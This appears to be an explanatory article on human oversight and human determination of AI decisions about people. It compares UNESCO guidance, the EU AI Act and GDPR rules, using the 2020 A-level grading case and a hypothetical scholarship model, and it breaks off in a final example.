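# Human oversight and human control of AI decisions about people: the principles in UNESCO and other international guidance

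## The guidance documents, their legal force and a working example

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what AI systems do, correct them where needed and answer for the results. It matters most where a system helps decide something about a person, such as whether they get a loan or a university place. Since 2019, governments and international bodies have issued a series of documents on the subject. The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence ("the Recommendation") has the widest backing. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021.

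An AI system is, roughly, software that works out an output, such as a prediction, a text or a recommendation, from the data it is given. Developers usually train it to do this. They collect many examples, the training set, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a program until its outputs fit the examples well. The finished program, called a model, produces outputs for cases that were never in the training set. No programmer writes the rule that the model applies. Partly for that reason, as the European Commission observes on its page about the EU's AI law, people often cannot find out why a system produced a given result, and so cannot easily tell whether it put a job applicant or a benefits claimant at an unfair disadvantage.

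The AI life cycle runs from the choice of problem and data, through training and deployment (putting the system to use), to monitoring and shutdown. The Recommendation also includes the system's financing and disassembly. The life cycle is defined broadly because whoever picks the training data may affect a decision more than the official who later signs it.

Four terms recur in the guidance, and writers often use them interchangeably. Human determination is the principle that a person makes the final decision. Human accountability is the duty of identifiable people or organisations to explain a decision, answer for it and bear its consequences. Human control is the power of people to shape what an AI system does at each stage of its life cycle, and to stop it. Human oversight is the work of watching a system's outputs and correcting them where needed, which a single reviewer or a public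 body can do. One can exist without another. For example, an official who signs every refusal makes the final decision but may have no power to change the model or switch it off.

### The documents

In May 2019, UNESCO and the Chinese government held a conference on AI and education in Beijing. The participants, including about fifty government ministers, agreed on the Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence and Education. Its recommendations are for governments and others concerned with education in UNESCO's member states, and it already contains the idea that AI should stay under human control and serve people. It is not legally binding, because a conference cannot commit the countries whose ministers attend it.

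The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles on 22 May 2019. The principles are a recommendation from the OECD's governing council, which revised them in 2024. They are meant for the governments that adhere to them, including several outside the OECD, and for "AI actors", the organisations and individuals that build or run AI systems. Adherence is a political commitment with no legal force.

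The Recommendation followed on 23 November 2021 (UNESCO, 2023). UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of all its member states, adopted it by acclamation. *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes it as the first truly global framework on AI, backed by 193 member states. That is nearly right, but the United States, home to the largest AI companies, had no vote because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until 2023. The Recommendation mainly addresses member states, both as lawmakers and as users of AI. It also offers ethical guidance to every AI actor, public or private, including universities that use AI systems.

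UNESCO's next text, *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*, was narrower. It came out in September 2023, about nine months after the release of ChatGPT, and covers systems that produce content such as text and images. It is mainly for governments, with advice for schools and universities. In 2024 UNESCO added two frameworks. The AI competency framework for students ("the student framework") has twelve blocks of competency and is for the people who write school curricula. The AI competency framework for teachers ("the teacher framework") has fifteen and is for the people who train teachers.

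The three education texts have a lower standing than the Recommendation, although all four have UNESCO's name on the cover. Experts wrote the 2023 guidance and the frameworks and UNESCO published them, but no assembly of states voted on them. The phrase "193 countries agreed" therefore describes the Recommendation, not the student framework. Each education text also has UNESCO's usual notice that the opinions are the authors' own and do not commit the organisation.

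In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The convention is a treaty, which states outside Europe may also join, and it binds only the states that ratify it. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it can enter into force. States that ratify it must apply it to their public authorities and to private bodies acting for those authorities, but they have more freedom over how to deal with the rest of the private sector. The benefit to a rejected applicant therefore depends mostly on the laws that the applicant's own country passes to carry out the treaty.

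### What soft law can do

Apart from the convention, all of these texts are soft law, meaning that states or international bodies adopt them and expect one another to follow them, but attach no legal penalty to ignoring them. According to Right to Education's *UNESCO instruments*, a reference page from a human rights organisation, states have a political and moral obligation to implement UNESCO's recommendations even though these are non-binding. UNESCO's constitution also requires each member state to submit a new recommendation to its competent national authorities within a year and to report to UNESCO on what it has done, but a state could meet both requirements without changing anything.

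Journalists raised the question of the Recommendation's legal force when it was presented. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) called the text "essentially non-binding" and reported the officials' reply that member states realise the world needs such an agreement and that it was a step in the right direction. This reply explains why states might want to comply but does not identify any consequence for a state that doesn't.

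One advantage of soft law is that governments will probably agree to more when the text doesn't bind them. AlgorithmWatch praised the rights that the non-binding Recommendation assigns to people affected by AI systems, and complained that the European Commission's draft AI law, still under negotiation in 2021, had no such language.

Still, a student who loses a scholarship cannot win a lawsuit just by showing that the university departed from the Recommendation. The student needs a statute, a contract or some other rule that a court will enforce. The two competency frameworks create no such rule, but they refer readers to laws that do, including the EU's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed how organisations handle personal data since 2018. These references help a teacher in Lisbon, where both laws apply, but a teacher in a country without comparable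 statutes learns about laws that apply elsewhere.

### When the EU AI Act's duties apply

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is binding law across the European Union. Article 2 covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, even if the provider is based outside the EU (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider is the organisation that builds or supplies a system, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it.

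The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices and leaves most systems, such as spam filters, alone. "High-risk" systems fall between the two. The European Commission's list of them includes tools that may determine a person's access to education, sort job applications or help to examine visa claims. The Act requires these systems to have, among other things, a risk assessment, good-quality data, automatic logs of activity, detailed documentation and "appropriate human oversight measures". The oversight requirement makes the principle in the international guidance a legal duty once it takes effect.

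The EU has postponed the start of the high-risk duties, which was originally 2 August 2026 for most uses. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, the EU's legislators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, and the amending law, widely known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Anything written before the summer of 2026 is likely to give the wrong date. The current timetable is as follows.

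| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools; duties on the AI literacy of staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, including duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
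| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including education, employment and migration |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The legislators gave their reasons in the recitals (the explanatory preamble) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that are to supervise the rules. The standards would set out what a provider has to do to comply, in terms an inspector could check. So two years after the EU wrote human oversight into law, it still had no agreed way to show that a system has it.

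The new dates do not depend on when the standards are ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law-firm note, stresses that the legislators chose fixed dates and advises companies not to count on a further extension. It also points out that the Act's bans already carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The amending law weakened one duty as well as postponing others. Since February 2025, the Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The amending law requires them only to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge because, according to its recitals, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones most.

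### The scholarship example

A hypothetical public university receives 10,000 applications for 1,000 scholarships. At ten minutes each, reading every application once would take nearly 1,700 hours, about a working year for one person. The university therefore uses a model that recommends yes or no for each application. Its developers used a training set of past applications, each with the decision the committee made at the time. A member of staff then confirms the model's recommendation or makes a different decision, called an override.

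In this invented case, the model has learned to predict what earlier committees would have done, which is not the same as learning who deserves a scholarship. Accuracy figures can also mislead. Nine in ten applicants must be refused, so a program that rejected everyone would match the final outcome in 9,000 of 10,000 cases. Because the number of awards is fixed, if the model marks exactly 1,000 applications "yes", a reviewer who gives an award to a rejected applicant has to take one away from another applicant.

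Each scholarship decision is AI-assisted, because the AI output is one input and a human formally decides. If the university sent out the model's answers with no meaningful human involvement, the decisions would be solely automated. Either way, they are high-stakes, at least for applicants who cannot afford to study without the money, because the effects on their prospects are serious and hard to reverse. If a software company supplied the model, the company is the provider and the university is the deployer. If the university built its own model, it would be both.

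Suppose the university is in an EU country. The European Commission's examples of high-risk uses in education include exam scoring but not scholarships, though an award that decides whether someone can enrol comes very close to deciding access to education. If the system does count as high-risk and its type first goes into use on or after 2 December 2027, the duties apply from the start. If the type was on the market or in use before that day, they apply only once its design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the European Union's recitals, this grace period applies to a system's type and model, not to each copy. A public university could therefore buy an unchanged older product in 2029 and still have until August 2030, while a private university with the same product would have no final deadline.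 It is not obvious whether retraining the model every year on the latest awards would count as a significant design change and so make the duties apply.

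## Which decisions about people the principles cover

Rules about human oversight need a threshold. A university that uses AI to rank scholarship applications may also use it to correct the spelling in its letters, and nobody expects a person to approve each correction. UNESCO and the EU set different thresholds, so one text may protect an applicant where another does not.

### The thresholds in UNESCO's texts

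Paragraph 26 of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets the main threshold. A human should make the final determination where people understand a decision to have an effect that is irreversible or difficult to reverse, or where it may be a matter of life and death. In other cases, paragraph 36 allows people to cede control to an AI system "in limited contexts", but they remain responsible.

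Except in matters of life and death, the test is how easily a decision's impact can be reversed, not how serious it is. An agency can repay a benefit that it wrongly stopped, but the family may have lost its home in the meantime. A rejected university applicant can apply again next year but will still have lost a year. An institution that wanted to automate its decisions would have a weak argument if it cited its appeals procedure as proof that they are easy to reverse, because the paragraph concerns the impact of a decision, and correcting the record does not always undo that impact.

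The Recommendation has a lower threshold for explanations. Under paragraph 40, people should get a meaningful explanation unless the effect on them is temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk. Paragraph 104, on education, calls for "strict requirements" when AI systems used in learning monitor students, assess their abilities or predict their behaviour, but does not list them. The paragraph on health care is much firmer. It says humans must always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, a rule the Recommendation does not extend to exam grades.

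The student framework comes closer to doing so. It uses the term high-stakes decisions and gives as examples inferring emotions, predicting aptitude, assigning scores and deciding admissions. Under the framework, algorithms should not assign scores or decide admissions. Not all of these examples are necessarily high-stakes decisions. Inferring that a student is bored is not a decision, although a teacher might base one on it, and a score may count for a great deal or for nothing. Taken literally, the rule on scores would stop schools from marking multiple-choice tests by machine, as they have done for decades.

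### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Under EU data protection law, whether a decision is covered depends on how it was made as well as how much it matters. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The processing does not have to involve AI and can be as simple as a spreadsheet formula.

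Organisations may still take such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

European data protection authorities still treat a decision as "solely" automated if an employee clicks "confirm" at the end but routinely passes on the output without influencing it.

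In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding the rules on automated decisions, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. The agency outlined its method but kept the weightings secret. It argued that it made no decision, because it only supplied information and its customers decided what to do with it.

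The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the applicant could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

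A company that sells scores to the scholarship office might therefore be making solely automated decisions, even though a committee signs every letter. This extends the ruling, which was about contracts, to public scholarships, which may not involve a contract. The Court also did not define "strongly". A committee that follows the score in 99% of cases looks like the German banks, but a careful committee might agree with an excellent model just as often.

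### The education uses in the AI Act

The threshold in the AI Act depends on what a system is for. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, has four entries on education and vocational training:

- determining access or admission, or assigning people to institutions;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning;
- assessing the level of education that a person will receive or be able to access;
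- monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for public comment, explain these entries with examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls them a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach.

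The draft removes most of the doubt about scholarships, which the Commission's shorter list of examples left out. A system that assesses an applicant's eligibility for a scholarship from income, expenses and family size is high-risk, because financial assistance determines access to education. The university's model does not measure need, but the same reasoning applies to applicants who depend on the money. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a prize for students who have already enrolled and paid.

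Under the Commission's draft, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, even if the reviewer can overturn every output. The Commission reasons that the class depends on the system's intended purpose, which stays the same whoever checks the output. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, an economic model of liability for AI oversight, reads the draft too narrowly, as refusing to reclassify a system when the reviewer cannot in fact overturn the output.

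A provider can exempt a listed system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past human decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Sorting applications by level of study and translating documents qualify. Scoring or ranking applications does not count as a narrow procedural task, and recommending an outcome does not count as preparation. The provider judges for itself whether an exemption applies, but it cannot exempt a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like a person's performance, reliability or behaviour. Educational systems on the list often profile people, so the exemptions will probably apply to fewer of them than the wording suggests.

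EU law and the student framework nearly agree on inferring emotions, because the Act bans it in educational institutions except for medical or safety reasons. They differ on the other uses. As the Commission points out, the Act allows high-risk systems that meet its requirements, so such systems may predict aptitude, assign scores and help decide admissions.

Some of this disagreement may be about wording. If the framework means only that an algorithm should not make the final decision on admissions, a university could follow it and still use a model for advice. But EU law does not always require a person to make the final decision. The Act requires that people can effectively oversee a system, but not that they make each decision, and Article 22 permits solely automated decisions with explicit consent or under a national law. A university could therefore comply with both laws and still do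 what the framework teaches students to reject. The framework's rule is easy for a fourteen-year-old to remember, but it is too simple for an institution because it applies equally to a mark in a spelling quiz and a place at medical school.

| Text | What brings a decision or system within it | What a human reviewer changes |
|---|---|---|
| The Recommendation, paragraph 26 | Effects that are irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death | Meets the principle if the reviewer makes the final decision |
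| The student framework | High-stakes decisions, such as scores and admissions | Meets it only if the framework allows AI to advise |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Takes the decision outside the article if the reviewer has real influence |
| AI Act, Annex III | An intended purpose on the list | Does not change the class; oversight is one of the duties |

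### England's A-level grades in 2020

The student framework refers to the grading of students during the COVID-19 pandemic. The best-known case comes from England, where students take A-level exams at about 18 and most university offers depend on the results. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams, then directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years. For each subject, schools submitted a ranking of the students and the grade that teachers thought each student would most likely have achieved.

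Ofqual's formula used the ranking but, in larger classes, ignored the teachers' grades. It started from the school's own results in the subject, usually over the previous three years, and adjusted them for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams. For each grade, the predicted share of students was

P = C + r(q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's past students who got the grade, q is the share that national data would predict for the 2020 students from their earlier exams, p is the same prediction for the school's past students, and r is the proportion of students with earlier results on record.

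Take an invented class of 25 at a school where 20% of past students got an A and none did better. If this year's group has stronger earlier results, worth four percentage points, and everyone's results are on record, the share rises to 24%, or six students. The six whom the teachers ranked highest get an A and the seventh gets a B, however good the seventh student's work is. If one student in a class that size usually failed, the student ranked last could fail too. (Ofqual also made a national adjustment at the end, which could move some of these grades.)

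Small classes were treated differently because a few past results are a poor guide. Where a school had five or fewer entries in a subject, students received the grades their teachers gave. Teachers' grades also counted in part for classes of up to about fifteen.

When the results came out on 13 August, 39.1% of grades were lower than the teachers' grades, most by one grade, and 2.2% were higher. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and 2.0 points at state comprehensives, partly because private schools have more small classes and so kept more of their teachers' generous grades.

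Students protested. On 17 August, four days after the results came out, the government and Ofqual gave everyone the teachers' grade, or the calculated one if it was higher. By then universities had filled many of their places, and not all of their decisions could be undone. According to UCAS, the university admissions service, about 15,000 applicants whose first choice had turned them down now had the grades they needed. The government lifted its cap on student numbers to make room.

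People had designed every step of the grading process, although Boris Johnson, then prime minister, later blamed a "mutant algorithm". Ministers chose the objective, Ofqual's staff wrote and tested the formula, and teachers ranked the students. The teachers' grades would have put about 38% of entries at A or above, compared with about 25% the year before. Anyone who had to keep the grade distribution steady would have had to lower many of them, with or without a computer. A human reviewer for every grade would have faced the same constraint as the scholarship reviewer with a fixed number of awards.

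No one in the process could look at a student's work and correct the calculated grade before it counted. Someone with that power could have helped a brilliant student at a school with poor past results, whom the formula had almost no way to reward. The lack of human control over individual results was therefore part of the fault, but the larger fault was the objective, which humans controlled throughout. Returning to teachers' grades did not make the results accurate either, since the share at A or above rose by about half in a single year.

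No court ruled on whether these were solely automated decisions. According to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, Ofqual said they were not, because teachers and exam board staff took part. Ofqual's argument is not very convincing, because the teachers supplied inputs but had no power over the output. The AI Act might not have covered the formula even if it had been in force in England, because its definition of AI leaves out systems that only carry out rules written by people.

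### Borderline cases

Exam-proctoring software watches candidates during a test and flags behaviour that might be cheating. If 100 of 10,000 candidates cheat, and the software flags 90% of the cheaters and 5% of the honest candidates, it flags 90 cheaters and 495 honest people, so more than four in five flags are wrong. The software is high-risk whether the university cancels every flagged exam, which makes its decisions solely automated, or has an investigator study each recording and decide, which makes them AI-assisted.

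However, the legal result can depend on whether the software or the human proctor noticed something odd first, even though the student faces the same accusation either way. The European Commission's examples include a tool that a proctor uses to confirm or reject a suspicion they already have. The Commission would exempt this tool as an improvement to a completed human activity. That is hard to reconcile with its own guidelines. A suspicion is hardly a completed assessment, and software that compares a student's keystrokes with those of known cheats evaluates that student's behaviour, which looks like profiling.

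Now suppose the scholarship office sorts its 10,000 applications by the model's score, and staff read only the top 2,000 to choose 1,000 winners. Decisions about those 2,000 applicants are AI-assisted. The other 8,000 applicants receive solely automated refusals, even if a committee formally approves the whole list. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a similar process for job applications: software scores and ranks the candidates, recruiters review a shortlist, and human resources staff make the final decision. In such a process, the ranking alone determines the outcome for candidates the recruiters never review.

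The refusals also need human determination more than the awards do, because a mistaken refusal may end someone's studies, while a mistaken award mainly costs the university money or deprives a better candidate of the place. But reading the other 8,000 applications at ten minutes each would take over 1,300 hours, most of the time the model was supposed to save.

Automated essay feedback that a student uses to improve a draft falls below nearly every threshold. The student can ignore it, and the Commission does not class tools that only support ongoing learning as high-risk. Paragraph 104 of the Recommendation may still apply, because it sets strict requirements for assessing abilities regardless of the stakes.

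The legal position changes when the feedback counts towards a grade. In one of the Commission's examples, a learning assistant that gives students a report with grades and advice after each unit is high-risk because teachers also use the reports to decide final grades. However, the risk class depends on the purpose that the provider has defined, and a teacher might start copying feedback scores into the mark book without the provider knowing. Under the Act, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, but the school would first have to notice the change.

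## Human determination: the case for leaving the final decision to a person

The Recommendation states the principle of human determination in two paragraphs. Paragraph 26 requires a person to make the final decision when its effects are hard to reverse. Paragraph 36, however, lets people cede control to AI systems "in limited contexts" and "for reasons of efficacy", as long as they make that choice themselves.

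The student framework teaches more bluntly that people should not cede determination to AI in high-stakes decisions. *Reflections on the UNESCO’s AI Competency Framework for students*, an independent commentary, places this lesson at the first of the framework's three levels, where students learn to explain why human decision-making authority matters in such cases.

The texts mostly agree if paragraph 36 is read as a general permission and paragraph 26 as its limit. A university may then let software schedule interviews without anyone's approval, but a person must make the final decision to refuse someone a place. The student framework repeats the limit in simpler words. The texts still differ on decisions that are serious but easy to reverse, such as an important grade that a teacher can correct the next day. The Recommendation allows a school to leave these decisions to a machine, but the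 framework does not.

Paragraph 36 also says that people should not cede life and death decisions "as a rule", which implies exceptions, while paragraph 26 states none. Some exceptions are sensible. For example, an implanted defibrillator has only seconds to shock a failing heart, too little time for a doctor to approve it. But the Recommendation does not explain who may grant an exception or on what grounds.

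Paragraph 26 requires human determination of the decision that has the impact, which in the scholarship example is the refusal of a particular applicant. A university therefore could not meet the requirement by arguing that its governing board determined all 10,000 outcomes when it voted to use the model, even though paragraph 36 treats ceding control as a human decision. If that vote were enough, every AI system would satisfy the principle, since somebody always decides to install it.

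### How the wording changed

UNESCO appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020 to write the Recommendation. Their first attempt, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), appeared in May and had no rule about who makes the final decision. After a consultation produced more than 50,000 comments, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated September, reserved life and death decisions for humans. Governments then negotiated the text. The draft that UNESCO (2021) sent to its General Conference contained the two paragraphs as the conference adopted them.

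| Draft | On relying on AI | Where a human must make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Humans "would have to share control" at times | No rule |
| September 2020 | Humans "would have to rely on" AI at times | Life and death |
| June 2021 | Humans "would choose to rely on" AI at times | Life and death, and effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse |

The change from "have to" to "choose to" means that an organisation can no longer excuse its use of a model by saying that it had no alternative. A scholarship office with 10,000 applications and two members of staff could have said this under the 2020 wording, but the adopted wording treats its use of the model as a choice that it must defend. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) gives no reason for the change, although it describes many other disputes over wording in detail.

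The experts also loosened the text. In May 2020 they wrote that AI systems should be built and used to assist humans in deciding. By September they had changed this to say that humans "can resort to AI systems" in deciding, so a system that decides by itself no longer conflicts with the paragraph.

In April 2021, the human rights group Global Partners Digital (GPD) objected in *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) that life and death was a very narrow set of circumstances. GPD wanted human determination wherever an AI decision seriously affects someone's human rights, and gave criminal sentencing as an example. By the end of June, governments had widened the threshold in paragraph 26 to include decisions whose effects are hard to reverse, which should cover a prison sentence. In August, GPD still thought the text too weak and asked for a rule covering any decision with legal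 effects, which is close to the test in the GDPR. However, its criticism quoted only the sentence about life and death and did not mention the broader one in paragraph 26.

Governments also removed the word "right" from the passage on telling people that an algorithm helped decide their case. The adopted paragraphs on human determination do not use the word either.

### The argument from dignity

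The two paragraphs contain no argument for human determination. Elsewhere, though, the Recommendation bases dignity on the equal worth of every human being and says that nobody should be "objectified" in dealings with AI systems. An argument along these lines is common among defenders of human decisions:

1. Some decisions affect a person's dignity and rights.
2. In such a decision, treating the person with respect requires a decider who can grasp their reasons and make exceptions.
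3. Machines cannot do this.
4. So a person must decide.

Few people would dispute that the opening premise applies to prison sentences or to the benefits a family lives on. Scholarships are less clear, because nobody has a right to win one. But an applicant to a public university can reasonably claim fair consideration, and a refusal may end their studies. The main objection is that dignity is an elastic idea, and someone could say that an automated library fine affects it too. The premise therefore needs a threshold, and a workable though imperfect one is how hard the decision is to reverse.

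The premise about respect is easiest to defend with an example. Suppose an applicant's marks fell in the year she nursed her dying father, and the application form has no place to mention this. A committee member who learns of it can see that the marks understate her ability, and perhaps that the year shows something admirable about her. No rule written in advance can cover every such circumstance, so someone has to be able to depart from the rule.

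But people accept many procedures in which nobody weighs their reasons. Some oversubscribed schools allocate places by lottery, and parents may find this fairer than an interview. The minimum age for a driving licence applies even to mature fifteen-year-olds. Discretion also allows favouritism, because an official who can make exceptions for deserving people can make them for well-connected ones.

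The premise holds in a narrower form, which limits the argument to decisions that assess a person. A scholarship committee judges applicants by their merit or promise, and someone judged this way has a reasonable complaint if the judge could not have taken in the most important fact about them. A child who loses a lottery has not been judged, so the argument does not cover random decisions, or purely formal ones, even when the stakes are high.

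The premises also do not establish that a person should make the final decision. A person can understand an applicant's reasons, but a reviewer who confirms 500 refusals in an afternoon does not. The argument supports requiring a decision-maker with time and attention, which a signature does not guarantee. And if the aim is to have someone who can consider unusual reasons, it might be enough to make such a person available to applicants who have them.

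### Statistical prediction against expert judgement

Critics of human determination can point to decades of evidence on the accuracy of expert judgement. Psychologists distinguish clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the information in their head, from mechanical prediction, in which a formula combines it the same way every time. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared the two. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%.

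That leaves about half of the studies as near ties, so the popular summary that formulas beat experts is a little too strong. Grove and Meehl had made the more careful claim, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, that the mechanical method is almost always at least as good. Even a tie favours the formula if it is cheaper. These studies are all more than 25 years old, so the result does not depend on modern AI.

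People seem to be good at collecting information about someone and worse at combining it into a judgement. This suggests that teachers should describe the student, interviewers should ask the questions and a formula should make the final judgement. Paragraph 26 requires nearly the reverse, in which a machine may do the preparation but a person always makes the final decision.

However, researchers can only run such comparisons where there is an outcome to check, such as whether a patient relapsed. A scholarship office could check whether its winners graduated. But whether to fund the applicants most likely to graduate or those the money would help most is a choice about what scholarships are for, and the office could not check that choice in the same way. Even if a model predicts graduation better than the committee does, the committee may not have been trying to pick the applicants most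 likely to graduate.

Human deciders are also inconsistent. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, mention that tired teachers grade less reliably, but they also repeat a warning that AI systems in admissions can reproduce existing biases on a large scale. If past committees undervalued applicants from rural schools, a model trained on their decisions will probably do so too, and it will do so every time, whereas an applicant who faces twenty different reviewers might get some who don't share the bias. But a consistent model is much easier to test. An auditor can change the school on a thousand applications and see how the scores change, which would be hard to do with a committee without the members noticing.

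Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the argument that machines would decide better because humans are flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also argue that automation changes the decision itself by favouring whatever can be put into numbers. The scholarship model, for example, uses the applicant's marks but has no information about her father. Their argument is weaker as a defence of actual committees, because it does not show that a reviewer with ten minutes per application gives those moral considerations any weight. Defenders of human decisions often compare a real machine with an ideal official, and their opponents sometimes do the opposite. Langford (2020), a legal scholar, asks that critiques of automated decisions rest on evidence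 and take account of the trade-offs between human and machine failure.

### A right to a human decision

*The right to human decision*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines this right as review of important AI decisions, such as those on housing loans, by humans with final authority. It reports that Canada, China, the European Union, the United States and others have endorsed the right. Together they govern most of the world's population. The paper adds that the proposals have had little public attention. Many of the endorsements are in ethics guidelines, which, like the Recommendation, an applicant cannot enforce.

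The best-known critic is the American legal scholar Aziz Huq, whose *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) observes that European law embraced such a right in the GDPR and that American law is moving the same way, above all in criminal justice, although no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. Huq examines the possible justifications for holding this right against the state and finds that none works in general. There are more direct remedies for inaccurate or badly reasoned machine decisions than putting a human in charge. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises the proposal as insisting on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. It also suggests that the public's preference for human deciders may fade, and even turn into demands for decisions by AI.

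Huq's argument is strong where the law defines the right answer. If a claimant is entitled to unemployment benefit and the machine makes fewer errors than officials do, a human decision makes the claimant more likely to lose the money. The argument is weaker for scholarships, because someone has to say what counts as a better decision before anyone can have a right to one. It is also harder to apply in practice. An applicant can usually find out whether a person decided the case, but would need data that only the university has to find out whether the system was better than the alternatives.

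Shany (2023) examines the case for this right in international human rights law by comparing its justifications with those that lawyers and states gave for new human rights in the past, rather than by offering a new moral theory. This comparison could show that international law is ready to recognise the right, but it would not answer Huq's question of whether the right is a good idea.

Another defence of human control is based on knowledge alone and does not appeal to dignity. According to *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical paper on when to trust AI, people should accept a system's recommendations by default once it has proved reliable. Someone must still step in when signals conflict or the system is working outside its field. This is a sensible reason to keep a person in the process today, but it supports human decisions only in the difficult cases, and it gets weaker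 as systems become better at recognising their own limits.

### Whether machines can grasp reasons in 2026

For years, the premise that machines cannot grasp reasons or make exceptions was almost obvious. It is still true of the scholarship model, which turns a fixed set of entries into a yes or no. If no entry covers a dying father, nothing the applicant writes about him can affect the result.

This claim is much harder to defend for current language models, which read and write ordinary text. Such a model can read the applicant's letter, explain why that year's marks are a poor guide to her ability, recommend an exception and answer questions about the recommendation.

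AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use generative AI in appeals over unemployment benefits, which would cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The tool uses the hearing transcript and the documents in evidence to analyse whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and at least one human referee reviews its analysis. A referee who agrees signs the ruling, while one who disagrees revises it and the state agency investigates the discrepancy. The plan therefore formally leaves the final decision to a person, but it makes disagreeing with the tool more work than agreeing.

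A defender of the premise can answer that writing a reason is different from acting on it, since a model's explanation may not describe the process that produced its recommendation. But people also invent reasons afterwards, and an official's explanation of a refusal is not a reliable record of how the official reached it. Testing whether a model makes exceptions in the right cases would be more useful. An agency could give the same set of unusual claims to the model and to experienced referees, then have a panel judge the results without knowing which came from the model.

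If the premise is a claim about ability, it is probably no longer true of the best systems. Some defenders will say that respect has to come from a fellow human being who could be in the applicant's position, whatever a system's abilities. Technical progress cannot refute this argument. But the argument sets a much stricter condition for respect, and ordinary practice does not support that condition well. Universities often hide students' names from examiners to make marking fairer, and students rarely feel disrespected by an anonymous examiner.

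Governments gave a more modest reason for treating machines differently when they negotiated the Recommendation. To uphold human oversight and determination, they kept a provision that AI systems should not have legal personality, the status that lets a person or company hold rights and duties. Japan asked to leave the question open because there is no international consensus on it. If an AI system cannot have legal duties, someone else must be answerable for its decisions. This is a reason to make a person answerable, but a person can be answerable for a decision that a machine made.

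### A more accurate model and a rejected applicant

Suppose the university replaces its model with one that predicts better than any reviewer which applicants will finish their degrees. If the model chose the 1,000 winners, 900 would graduate, compared with 870 if the committee chose them. The model rejects the applicant who nursed her father.

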